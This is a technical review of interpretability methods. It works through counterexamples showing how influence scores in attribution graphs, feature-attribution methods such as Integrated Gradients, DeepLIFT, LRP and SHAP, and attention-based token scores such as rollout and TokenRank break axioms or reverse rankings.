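Cancelling paths can also change the order of other nodes. Suppose y is the only input to m, with a weight of 1, and the output gets 0.6 from m and 0.4 from x. The influence of y is 0.6, so it ranks above x. Now connect an extra unit to m through two relays that add +1 and −1. The activity of m stays the same, but y now supplies only a third of the absolute weight entering m, so its influence drops to 0.2 and it ranks below x. Adding only a dummy has reversed the order, and locality does not rule this out because the dummy is connected.

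Adding up signed effects too early causes the opposite problem. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) build attribution graphs for image generators, where the same internal feature may be active at hundreds of positions in a picture. They combine these positions into one node by summing their signed edges. They point out that a feature that helps at one position and hurts at another then gets only a small edge, but they didn't find this to be the main limitation in their own examples. They also keep a map of where each feature is active.

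### Identical copies

Suppose x feeds the output with a weight of 0.6 and y feeds it with a weight of 0.4. We replace x with two copies that have the same inputs and activity as x, but half its outgoing weight. The network still computes the same function, and the two copies together have the same influence that x had. But each copy scores 0.3, so y now ranks first.

Something similar probably happens in real graphs. Ameisen and colleagues often found many features with similar roles in one graph, and concluded that a single feature is often best understood as a partial contributor to a component of the mechanism. They group such features into "supernodes" and admit that the grouping is somewhat subjective.

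Ranking groups instead of single features solves the problem of copies, but adding up the scores in a group counts the same path twice if one member feeds another. In a chain where x feeds y, y feeds the output and there are no other edges, both nodes have an influence of 1, so the group would score 2. A better group score is the probability that a walk visits the group at all, which is 1 here. Someone still has to decide where to draw the boundaries between groups, and a merged group always scores at least as high as either of the original groups.

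### Removing a node reverses the others

In an example graph, a, b and c feed the output with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and b is also the only input to c.

| Node | Influence in the full graph | Influence after removing c and renormalising |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| b | 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 | 0.47 |
| c | 0.25 | – |

Removing the lowest-ranked node, c, reverses the order of a and b because c carried part of b's influence. The order would reverse even without renormalising, with scores of 0.40 for a and 0.35 for b. If all the effects are positive, setting b to zero in the full network removes 60% of the output and setting a to zero removes 40%, so the full graph gives the right ranking.

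Pruning a graph to make it readable removes this sort of node. Ameisen and colleagues keep the highest-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold. In the example, a and b account for 1.00 of the total of 1.25, or exactly 80%, so the rule removes c.

Whether the reversal matters in practice depends on what a program does next. Ameisen and colleagues choose nodes by their scores in the full graph. They then renormalise the smaller graph and recompute influence, but use the new scores only to decide which edges to keep. Mazur and colleagues do the same. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to predict whether a language model's code is correct, takes the scores that the pruning routine returned and keeps those of the surviving nodes.

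The risk is therefore greatest for someone who receives a pruned graph and computes a ranking from it. In this example, ranking the nodes before pruning avoids the mistake, but replacing c with an error node does not. Mazur and colleagues make this kind of replacement for features that their program has found but not traced back further. The error node would keep a's influence at 0.40, but b's would still fall to 0.35 because error nodes have no inputs.

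### What happens when researchers switch features off

The examples show what can go wrong, but not how often. To find out, researchers can switch off a feature in the real model (an ablation) and compare the effect with the graph's prediction.

Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change best, followed by the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output. Both did better than the feature's activity alone.

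They also tested predictions about pairs of features by ablating one and measuring the change in the other. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects, which is 1 when the two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. Mazur and colleagues ran a related test on three image generators. For each graph, they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured the effects on the other 29.

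| Model | Features whose graphs the researchers tested | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (Ameisen and colleagues) | Text | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1[schnell] (Mazur and colleagues) | Image | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1[schnell] (Mazur and colleagues) | Text | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1[dev] (Mazur and colleagues) | Image | 0.62 |
| SD3.5-medium (Mazur and colleagues) | Image | 0.58 |

These correlations are well above chance, but they still allow many pairs to be ordered wrongly. For single graphs of FLUX.1[schnell], they ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The largest effects were the easiest to predict. Among pairs with similar predicted effects in the low and middle range, the actual effects could differ by a factor of ten or more, so the order in the middle of such a ranking means little. The graphs also came from the researchers' own case studies, and the test left out features with low influence, so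 it could not have detected a group of features with low scores and large effects.

Agreement also depends on what replaces a signal when it is switched off. *FlyHack* (2026) tested attributions for single connections, rather than influence scores, in a model of the visual system whose wiring follows a map of real neurons. When the attribution and the ablation both replaced a connection's signal with its average value, the Spearman correlation was 0.87. When the attribution used zero but the ablation used the average, it fell to 0.13. The edges of an attribution graph measure contributions relative to zero, so a ranking based on them may be a poor guide to the effects of replacing features with their averages.

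A harder test is to make the model give a particular different answer. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited single facts in a language model, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and looked for the features whose role in the graph changed. Then, in the unedited model, they adjusted those features to suppress the old answer or promote the new one. For comparison, they also adjusted an equal number of the highest-influence features. The table shows how far adjusting the top 5% moved the answer's logit, relative to the average over the vocabulary.

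| Aim | Features whose role changed | Features with the highest influence |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Promote the new answer | 9.98 | 5.90 |

Influence was about as good as the other method for suppression. It was better, at −35.3 against −24.8, when both methods could use only features that the edit had changed more than it did on unrelated prompts. It was clearly worse at promoting a new answer. Friedman and Song also found that single features rarely changed the answer much, as we would expect if several features together represent one concept.

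The gap was much larger in an experiment in Birardi and Paulo's *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026). They started from prompts such as one asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and grouped features by how they responded to related prompts, which produced groups such as "Texas" and "Austin". They then tried to switch the model from one answer to another by suppressing the groups for the first and amplifying those for the second. Across four subjects, this worked for 19% to 78% of pairs. When they instead chose features by influence, matching the total influence of the groups, it worked for only about 1% to 7%.

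Some of that gap may come from the design, because the groups' result is the best of seven combinations for each pair. But a separate test with Austin as the target is hard to explain that way. The groups redirected 40 of 49 states' prompts to Austin, while the features with the highest influence redirected at most 6, even when their total influence was greater than that of the groups.

Hanna and Ameisen's planning experiments suggest a reason. Only a small share of the total influence flowed through planning features, such as the one for "accountant". Yet ablating those features made the model worse at choosing "an", and amplifying them to five times their usual activity improved its choices on sentences where it had failed. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze the other features, so indirect paths mattered. They suspect that most of the influence flows through features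 that promote articles in general and raise "a" and "an" together.

A feature can therefore contribute a lot to an answer without favouring it over the alternatives. Suppose an "article" feature adds 5 to the logits of both "a" and "an", while an "accountant" feature adds 1 to "an" only. Their shares of the influence on "an" are 5/6 and 1/6, so the article feature ranks first. If we start the backward walk from the difference between the two logits instead, the article feature's edge is 5 − 5 = 0, and the accountant feature has all the influence.

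## Which feature attribution scores break which axioms

Sarpong and Commey's matrix compares 27 methods against nine axioms. It is a good place to start, but some of its entries are wrong, and others hold only under unstated conditions. Whether most of the doubtful entries are correct depends on what the axiom applies to. Sundararajan and colleagues define dummy, symmetry and implementation invariance in terms of the function a network computes. On that strict reading, a feature that never changes the output must get a score of zero, regardless of the network's wiring or the data.

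### Gradients

The plain gradient scores a feature by the slope of the output at the input. Sarpong and Commey show its main weakness, called saturation, with f = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1 and a baseline of 0. The output rises by 0.993 from the baseline, but the curve is almost flat at the input, so the gradient is only about 0.034. Gradient times input gives the same score because the input is 1. Integrated Gradients gives 0.993, as completeness requires.

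Saturation can reverse a ranking. If we add a term 0.1x₂ and set both features to 1, the two gradient scores rank x₂ first because they give it 0.1 and x₁ only 0.034, although x₁ produced 0.993 of the 1.093 output. This ranking correctly shows which feature matters more for a tiny change, but not which one contributed more to the output.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can also change the ranking. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which investments of $100,000 (x₁) and $1,000 (x₂) grow into a capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so x₂ ranks first. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000 (the paper misprints the second number as 1,000), so x₁ ranks first. If we measure x₁ in thousands of dollars, its gradient becomes 1,050 and the gradient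 ranking reverses, while gradient times input stays the same. A change of units that moves the zero point, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, can still change gradient times input.

The matrix incorrectly lists both scores as violating symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the output and their values are equal, their slopes are also equal. Both scores also satisfy dummy and implementation invariance.

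### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation breaks the dummy axiom. Ordinary backpropagation computes gradients by passing a signal backwards from the output, layer by layer. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals at every ReLU. For example, the function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0. At x = 1, the positive signal passes through one copy and the method discards the negative signal at the other, so x gets a score of 1 although x never affects the output.

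The opposite error occurs in a network from Sundararajan and colleagues, which we can call F:

F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

The signal that reaches ReLU(x₂) is never positive, so x₂ always gets a score of 0, even though changing x₂ from 1 to 0 at (3, 1) would raise the output from 1 to 2. Replacing ReLU(x₂) with the equivalent x₂ + ReLU(−x₂) changes the score to −1, because the negative signal then reaches x₂ directly. Sarpong and Commey also describe an experiment in which the heatmaps from guided backpropagation looked much the same after researchers had replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

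Grad-CAM makes heatmaps from a late layer of an image classifier. The layer holds several maps, each recording where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. For each map, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions and multiplies the map by that average. It then adds up the resulting maps and sets negative totals to zero.

Grad-CAM's averaging step can give credit to positions that don't affect the output. Suppose a single map has the values 1 and 3 at its two positions, and the output equals the left value. The gradients are 1 and 0, which average to 1/2, so Grad-CAM gives 0.5 to the left position and 1.5 to the right, ranking the unused position first. The variant HiResCAM skips the averaging and gives 1 and 0. Grad-CAM can also violate symmetry. If the map holds x₁ and x₁ + x₂ and the output equals the sum, two pixels with the value 1 get scores of 0.5 and 1, even though they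 affect the output equally.

Sarpong and Commey say that Grad-CAM is implementation-invariant if the network itself averages each map before computing the output, but that condition isn't enough. For example, one network copies a two-pixel image into a map and outputs the map's average. Another network gives each position in its map the sum of its neighbours, counting zero beyond the edges, and also outputs the average. The two networks agree on every image. For an image with the values (3, 1), the first map is (3, 1), the second is (1, 3), and both outputs are 2, but Grad-CAM highlights the left pixel in the first network and the right pixel in the second.

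### The disputed entries for DeepLIFT and LRP

DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and the baseline. Under its usual "Rescale" rule, it replaces the slope at each nonlinearity with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides each unit's score among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.

One of Sarpong and Commey's tables lists both methods as implementation-invariant under their standard rules. Their main matrix makes both entries conditional. Sundararajan and colleagues say that neither method satisfies the axiom, and they compare F with this network:

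G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

F and G compute the same function because the quantities inside their outer ReLUs differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are 0. The table gives the scores at (3, 1), where the output is 1, using (0, 0) as the baseline.

| Method | Scores in F | Scores in G |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
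| LRP, ignoring biases | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| LRP, counting biases | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |

Sundararajan and colleagues are right that DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance, because it gives different scores for F and G, which compute the same function. In F, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1/2, so DeepLIFT halves the contributions of 3 and −1, and x₁ gets 1.5. In G, the outer ratio is 1, but ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by only 2 while x₁ rises by 3, so x₁ gets 2. The example uses the Rescale rule and contains only additions and ReLUs, so DeepLIFT can break the axiom even with that rule and in a simple network.

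Ratios of finite changes do multiply correctly along a single chain of steps, as slopes do, because the middle terms cancel. They say otherwise, so their explanation needs a correction. The problem arises when several inputs meet at one unit, because the ratio there describes the inputs' joint change but not how to divide it among them.

LRP can satisfy either completeness or implementation invariance here, but not both, depending on how it treats the bias, the constant −1 in F. Leaving the bias out of the total makes the contributions of 3 and −1 add up to 2, and dividing a score of 1 in proportion gives 1.5 and −0.5. The formula in Ancona and colleagues includes the bias, so the total is 1, x₁ gets 3 and x₂ gets −1. They prove that this version equals gradient times input on every ReLU network, so it is implementation-invariant, but its scores add up to 2 when the output is 1.

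In a ReLU network with no biases and a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT and both versions of LRP reduce to gradient times input, and all of them satisfy both axioms. Sarpong and Commey state this condition for LRP in an appendix, and their entry is correct under it.

DeepLIFT can violate both dummy and symmetry, although the matrix also lists it as always satisfying them. Dummy fails in the model F − G + 0.4x₃, whose output is 0.4x₃ because F and G always cancel. At (3, 1, 1), DeepLIFT and the version of LRP that ignores biases give −0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. By absolute value, the two features that never affect the output both outrank the only one that does. Symmetry fails in F(x₁, x₂) + G(x₃, x₂), where x₁ and x₃ are interchangeable but get 1.5 and 2 when both equal 3. The same construction breaks symmetry for guided backpropagation.

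DeepLIFT can violate completeness, the property it was designed to have. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). At (3, 1) the output is 2, but if the multiplication passes back its ordinary gradient, each feature gets 2 and the total is 4. In their experiments, DeepLIFT was usually a close and much faster substitute for Integrated Gradients, but it failed on a recurrent network for film reviews, whose gates multiply signals.

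### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion sets one feature to its baseline and records how far the output drops. It satisfies implementation invariance because it depends only on outputs, and it also satisfies dummy and symmetry. It fails completeness because its scores can sum to more or less than the change in output from the baseline. With a baseline of 0, the model x₁·x₂ at (1, 1) outputs 1, but each feature scores 1, for a total of 2. The model max(x₁, x₂) also outputs 1 at that point, but each feature scores 0 because the other keeps the output at 1. If 0.1x₃ were added to the second model, with x₃ = 1, x₃ would rank first with a score of 0.1.

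People often occlude whole patches of an image at once, so an unused pixel shares the score of its patch. Ancona and colleagues found that patch size changed the heatmap considerably, and that only larger patches focused it on the main subject.

Ancona and colleagues also propose sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n features to add up to the change in output from removing those n features together. Occlusion satisfies it for n = 1, and completeness is the case where n is the number of features. For x₁·x₂, n = 1 requires scores of 1 and 1, while n = 2 requires a total of 1, so no scores can satisfy both. They prove that the methods they compare satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only when the model is linear.

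The conflict affects rankings. In one of their examples, removing pixels from a handwritten digit in Occlusion's order changed the output faster for about the first 20 pixels, but Integrated Gradients' order changed it more after that. Occlusion is better than Integrated Gradients at finding a few features that matter individually, and worse at finding a large group that matters together.

LIME switches random combinations of features off, then fits a linear function to the outputs, giving more weight to combinations closer to the original input. For x₁·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), weighting all eight combinations equally gives each feature a score of 1/4, so the scores add up to 3/4 instead of 1. Whether LIME satisfies the dummy axiom depends on its weights. For x₁·x₂ with an unused x₃, equal weights correctly give x₃ a score of 0, but leaving out the combination with all features off gives it 1/8.

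Sources also disagree about whether LIME satisfies sensitivity, the axiom that forbids a zero score for a feature when the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the outputs differ. The matrix marks the axiom as satisfied, but Sundararajan and colleagues say that nothing guarantees this. Both can be right, because LIME has more than one form. If it switches features to their baseline values, the fitted slope reflects the difference in output. If it adds small amounts of noise to an input on a flat part of the function, the slope is 0.

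### KernelSHAP and correlated features

KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression as LIME, but with special weights and a requirement that the scores be complete. If it runs on every combination of features, its scores equal the Shapley values. There are usually too many combinations to run, so it samples some of them, and the axioms then hold only approximately.

KernelSHAP can violate dummy when it samples too few feature subsets. As an extreme case, suppose a model computes x₁·x₂ and ignores x₃, all three features are 1, and KernelSHAP samples only "x₁ alone" and "x₂ alone". The output is 0 both times, so x₁ and x₂ get 0, and completeness then requires x₃ to get the whole output of 1. Larger samples make such errors small. Sarpong and Commey's matrix marks only KernelSHAP's consistency and monotonicity as conditional on sampling, but the same condition applies to dummy and symmetry.

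Even exact Shapley values can credit an unused feature if the value function is conditional, as in the mortality model that did not use body mass index. Suppose the model is f = x₁, each feature is 0 or 1 equally often, and x₁ and x₂ agree 90% of the time. At (1, 1), the value function is:

| Features known | Expected output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.9 |
| both | 1 |

The score of x₁ is the average of 0.5 and 0.1, which is 0.3. The score of x₂ is the average of 0.4 and 0, which is 0.2, although the model never uses x₂. In general, if the features agree with probability p, the unused feature gets a score of (p − 1/2)/2.

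This can rank an unused feature above a used one. If we add 0.3x₃ to the model, where x₃ is another fair coin independent of the rest, x₃ gets 0.15 and ranks below the unused x₂. Symmetry also fails in the model x₁ + x₃, where x₁ and x₃ are interchangeable, but x₁ gets 0.3 because part of its credit goes to x₂, while x₃ gets 0.5.

### TreeSHAP and gain

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for tree-based models. Sarpong and Commey note that it supports two value functions. The marginal version uses a reference dataset. The path-dependent version sends the input down the tree and, at a split on an absent feature, follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training examples.

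Path-dependent TreeSHAP can violate dummy and implementation invariance, although the matrix lists TreeSHAP as satisfying both without conditions. Using the same data, we can represent f = x₁ by a short tree that splits only on x₁, or by a long tree that splits on x₂ first and then on x₁ in both branches. When only x₂ is known, the short tree gives an expected output of 0.5, so the scores at (1, 1) are 0.5 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The long tree follows the branch for x₂ = 1, where x₁ is 1 in 90% of the examples, so the expected output is 0.9 and the scores are 0.3 and 0.2. The marginal version gives 0.5 and 0 for both trees.

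Gain, an older score for trees, adds up how much the splits on each feature reduce the squared error over the training data. It ranks features for the whole dataset, not for one prediction. Sarpong and Commey note that it fails consistency, as in the case of x₁·x₂. With one training example for each of the four combinations of 0 and 1, a tree that splits on x₁ first gives x₁ a gain of 0.25 and x₂ a gain of 0.5. This already breaks symmetry, and splitting on x₂ first would reverse the order. If 0.1x₂ is added to the model, the usual tree-building procedure, which picks the split with the largest gain, starts with x₂. The gains become 0.5 for x₁ and 0.36 for x₂, so x₂ falls from first place to second even though the model relies on it more than before.

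### Testing the axioms on trained networks

A proof that a formula satisfies an axiom doesn't guarantee that a program computing it will, because programs approximate the formula. In *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022), Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues proposed a direct test. They kept an image classifier fixed and generated small patches on a background of random noise. One patch raised the score for class A. They optimised another to raise the score for class B while leaving A's score unchanged, whether or not A's patch was present. A heatmap for class A should then assign no attribution to B's patch, so they measured the share of the total attribution that B's patch received. They designed the test for methods such as Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values using DeepLIFT.

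The test is stricter than the dummy axiom because it checks B's patch only when it is fully present or fully absent. For example, take the model f = x₁ + 6x₁x₂(1 − x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Switching x₂ between 0 and 1 never changes the output, so baseline Shapley gives scores of 1 and 0. Integrated Gradients gives 2 and −1 because the output depends on x₂ at the values in between. Integrated Gradients would therefore fail the test without violating its own dummy axiom.

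Khakzar and colleagues also generated pairs of patches that each produce the full score alone, and expected a good method to credit both equally. They measured this by correlating the two patches' credits. This measure can miss a consistent bias, because a method that always gave one patch twice as much credit as the other would have a perfect correlation.

In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) simulated data with known feature effects. They trained a ReLU network on 2,000 examples of an outcome equal to X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise. The gradient scores for X₁, X₂ and X₄ were close to 1 for almost every example, even when the feature's value was near 0 and the feature contributed almost nothing. X₂ averaged 2, so its average contribution was about 2 relative to a baseline of zero, but about 0 relative to its own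 mean. Koenen and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and less because some give poorer explanations.

### Shapley values for sampled text

Language models usually choose each word at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can produce a different answer every time, and v(S) has no single value. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine which axioms still hold in this setting. They remove parts of a prompt and measure how similar the new answer is to the answer to the full prompt. The table gives their conclusions about four variants and the number of model calls each would need for a ten-part prompt.

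| Variant | Completeness | Symmetry | Dummy | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer every time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Shapley, saved answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three parts | No | No | Yes | 64 |
| Removing one part at a time | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

Completeness relies on values cancelling when the scores are added. With two parts, a and b, the value of "a alone" counts positively towards a's score and negatively towards b's. If the program generates a new answer each time, and "a alone" gets 0.8 for one score and 0.6 for the other, the total is off by 0.1. Averaging over more answers reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it. Saving the first answer to each partial prompt and reusing it removes the error and requires a tenth of the calls.

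The entries for symmetry and dummy are weaker guarantees than they seem. Naudot and colleagues guarantee a score of zero only if the measured values are identical with and without the part in question. A word that has no effect on the model's distribution of answers will still usually get a nonzero score, because the answers with and without it are sampled separately. This is true even with saved answers, which satisfy the axioms only for the answers saved in that run. Another run could save different answers and rank the parts differently. Naudot and colleagues also warn that saving answers can make a model look less random than it is.

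The sliding window computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time, keeps everything outside the window in the prompt, and averages each part's scores over the windows that contain it. This can give interchangeable parts different scores. The paper's worked example mistakenly drops the parts outside the window, but a simpler case supports the same conclusion. Suppose a prompt has three parts, a, b and c, and the value is 1 if a and b are both present and 0 otherwise. With a window of two, a and b each get 1/2 in the window they share. In the window with b and c, a is always present, so b gets 1 and c gets 0. The averages are 1/2 for a, 3/4 for b and 0 for c, so b ranks above a only because it is in the middle and appears in both windows.

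In a small experiment, Naudot and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini to diagnose illnesses from lists of symptoms, and compared each variant's scores with those from generating a new answer every time. Agreement was most stable with saved answers, less stable with the sliding window, and least stable when removing one symptom at a time. The comparison is limited because the reference scores were themselves random, and cosine similarity, the measure of agreement, doesn't directly test whether the symptoms are ranked in the same order.

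### The scores compared

The table applies dummy and symmetry to the function that the model computes. Integrated Gradients satisfies all four axioms, although it fails demand monotonicity.

| Score | Completeness | Dummy | Symmetry | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Only for special cases, such as linear models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
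| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | No | No | No | No |
| Grad-CAM | No | No | No | No |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Yes, if the network doesn't multiply signals | No | No | No |
| LRP, ignoring biases | Adds up to the whole output | No | No | No |
| LRP, counting biases, on ReLU networks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Occlusion of single features | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
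| LIME | No | Depends on the weights | Yes, if it uses all combinations | Yes, for the same combinations |
| KernelSHAP, all combinations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| KernelSHAP, sampled | Yes | No | No | Yes, for the same sample |
| Conditional Shapley values | Yes | No | No | Yes, for the same data |
| TreeSHAP, marginal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Yes | No | No | No |
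| Gain | Doesn't apply | No | No | No |

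## Which attention-based token scores break which axioms

A language model computes attention weights every time it reads a prompt. These weights look like token importances, and ranking tokens by them takes no extra runs of the model.

Most language models are transformers, which have many layers, each with several attention heads. In a head, token i assigns token j a weight αᵢⱼ. The head computes these weights with softmax, which exponentiates token i's raw score for each token and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head also computes a value vector vⱼ for each token, which holds the information the token passes on. The head's output for token i is Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ.

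The weights form a graph whose nodes are tokens. Models that write text from left to right use a causal mask, so each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. With three tokens, the weights might be:

| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| From token 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Four scores turn such a table into a ranking. Attention received adds up each column, attention rollout multiplies the tables of successive layers, and attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities. TokenRank applies the idea behind PageRank to a single table.

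None of the four scores uses the value vectors, so each can break completeness, dummy, symmetry and implementation invariance. If a head gives every token the same value vector, its output is that vector whatever the weights are. Two such heads with weights of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) compute the same function but rank the tokens in opposite orders, while symmetry would require a tie. Completeness fails because attention is never negative, so the scores can't add up to a negative change in the output.

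The causal mask also biases attention received toward earlier tokens. The column totals in the example are 1.7, 0.8 and 0.5, but token 1 can receive attention from three tokens and token 3 only from itself. Even if every token spread its attention evenly, the totals would be 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. Dividing each total by the number of tokens that could contribute to it gives 0.57, 0.40 and 0.50, which swaps the ranks of tokens 2 and 3. This removes only part of the bias, since evenly spread attention would still give 0.61, 0.42 and 0.33.

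### Attention sinks and the dummy axiom

In trained language models, the first token usually gets far more attention than its meaning justifies. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites a finding that the first token gets the largest attention weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. A token that gets a lot of attention but carries little information is called an attention sink.

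Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads in which the first token's average attention was above 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B, 99% of heads met this threshold on ordinary text, and 91% met it on random sequences of tokens. Which token ranks first by attention therefore has little to do with the text.

Softmax is part of the cause. It makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is useful, so training favours putting the spare attention somewhere harmless. When Gu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with attention weights that didn't have to add up to 1, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2%.

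A token with a large attention weight adds little to the output if its value vector is close to zero. Suppose the last of three tokens attends to the three tokens with weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and their values are the single numbers 0, 2 and 4. The output is 0.8 · 0 + 0.15 · 2 + 0.05 · 4 = 0.5. If "absent" means that a token's value becomes 0 while the weights stay fixed, removing the first token doesn't change the output, so it is a dummy and should score 0. If the attention weight is used as the score, the token gets 0.8 and ranks first.

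The result changes if "absent" means that the head can't attend to the token. Softmax then raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output rises to 2.5. The first token isn't a dummy under this convention, because its presence lowers the others' weights. Attention weights can still break the axiom, though. If all three values were 2, deleting either earlier token would leave the output at 2, but both would still have positive scores.

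Gu and colleagues produced the first kind of violation in trained models. They added an extra position to every head, with a value vector fixed at zero, and let the model learn how much attention to give it. About 73% of heads had a sink at this position, no heads had one at the first token, and the models predicted text as well as ordinary ones did. However, *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting a sink such as the marker at the start of the text can badly degrade a model that has learned to rely on it.

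Ordinary sinks are close to being dummies, but they still affect the model's output. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured the first token's value vector in five LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral models. Its median length was 5% to 30% of a typical value vector's, and it pointed slightly away from the others. When Cunningham and Cirone (*Contribution Weights*, 2026) shrank this vector towards zero in most layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose steadily. They think the vector cancels noise from many weakly attended tokens.

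Removing the most-attended tokens from the ranking would be risky. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studies models that read images and text. In most of the model families with sinks among the image tokens, those sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the output's size. In some layers of Gemma-4, however, the sinks had value vectors of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output's direction considerably.

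### Attention rollout and depth

After the first layer, each position holds a mixture of information from several tokens, so attention to a position is no longer attention to one word. In 2020 Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed rollout and flow as two ways to trace attention back to the input. For rollout, let A⁽ᵗ⁾ be the table for layer t, averaged over its heads, and let I be the identity matrix. Then

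P = R⁽ᵀ⁾ ⋯ R⁽²⁾R⁽¹⁾, with R⁽ᵗ⁾ = ½I + ½A⁽ᵗ⁾.

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries each position's content past the attention step unchanged. The last row of P scores the input tokens for their influence on the next word. If every layer has the weights in the first table, the scores depend on depth as follows:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
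| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Adding layers reverses the whole ranking, although the attention weights are the same in every layer. Each layer moves some of the score to earlier tokens, and any score that reaches the first token stays there because that token attends only to itself.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a general version of this. They treat the mask as a directed graph and leave out residual connections. As long as the model's weight matrices stay within certain bounds, every token's share except the first one's shrinks exponentially with depth, whatever the text. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for evenly spread attention, also without residual connections. With H layers, the density of influence at a fraction x of the way through a long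 prompt is

(ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

Integrating this shows that the first tenth of the prompt has 10% of the influence with one layer, 33% with two and 80% with four.

Wu and colleagues' theorem does not establish that the mask also creates attention sinks, because it concerns influence accumulated over many layers, while a sink is a large weight in a single head. Some evidence does support a link. When all tokens can attend to a whole block of opening tokens, their theory predicts that influence spreads over that block, and sinks appear throughout it in trained models. But Gu and colleagues found that sinks emerged only after one or two thousand training steps, although the mask was there from the start.

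In real models, influence doesn't collapse onto the first token as rollout predicts. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured influence in ten language models by the gradient of the predicted word's probability with respect to each input token. Averaged over many texts, influence was typically highest at the beginning and end of the prompt. They compared these profiles with rollout's using a distance that would be 1 if all the influence were at the wrong end. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.60 when rollout gave attention and the residual connection equal weight, as is usual, and 0.09 when they estimated the relative weights from each layer's activity.

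Much of rollout's bias therefore comes from the fixed ½. But the experiment tested average profiles by position, and a score could match those perfectly while ranking the words of a particular prompt badly.

### TokenRank

*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) treats one head's attention table A as a random walk that moves from token i to token j with probability αᵢⱼ. The attention a token receives, divided by the number of tokens, is the probability that the walk is at that token after one step from a uniformly random start. TokenRank is the long-run probability of being at each token, given by the stationary vector π, which satisfies πA = π.

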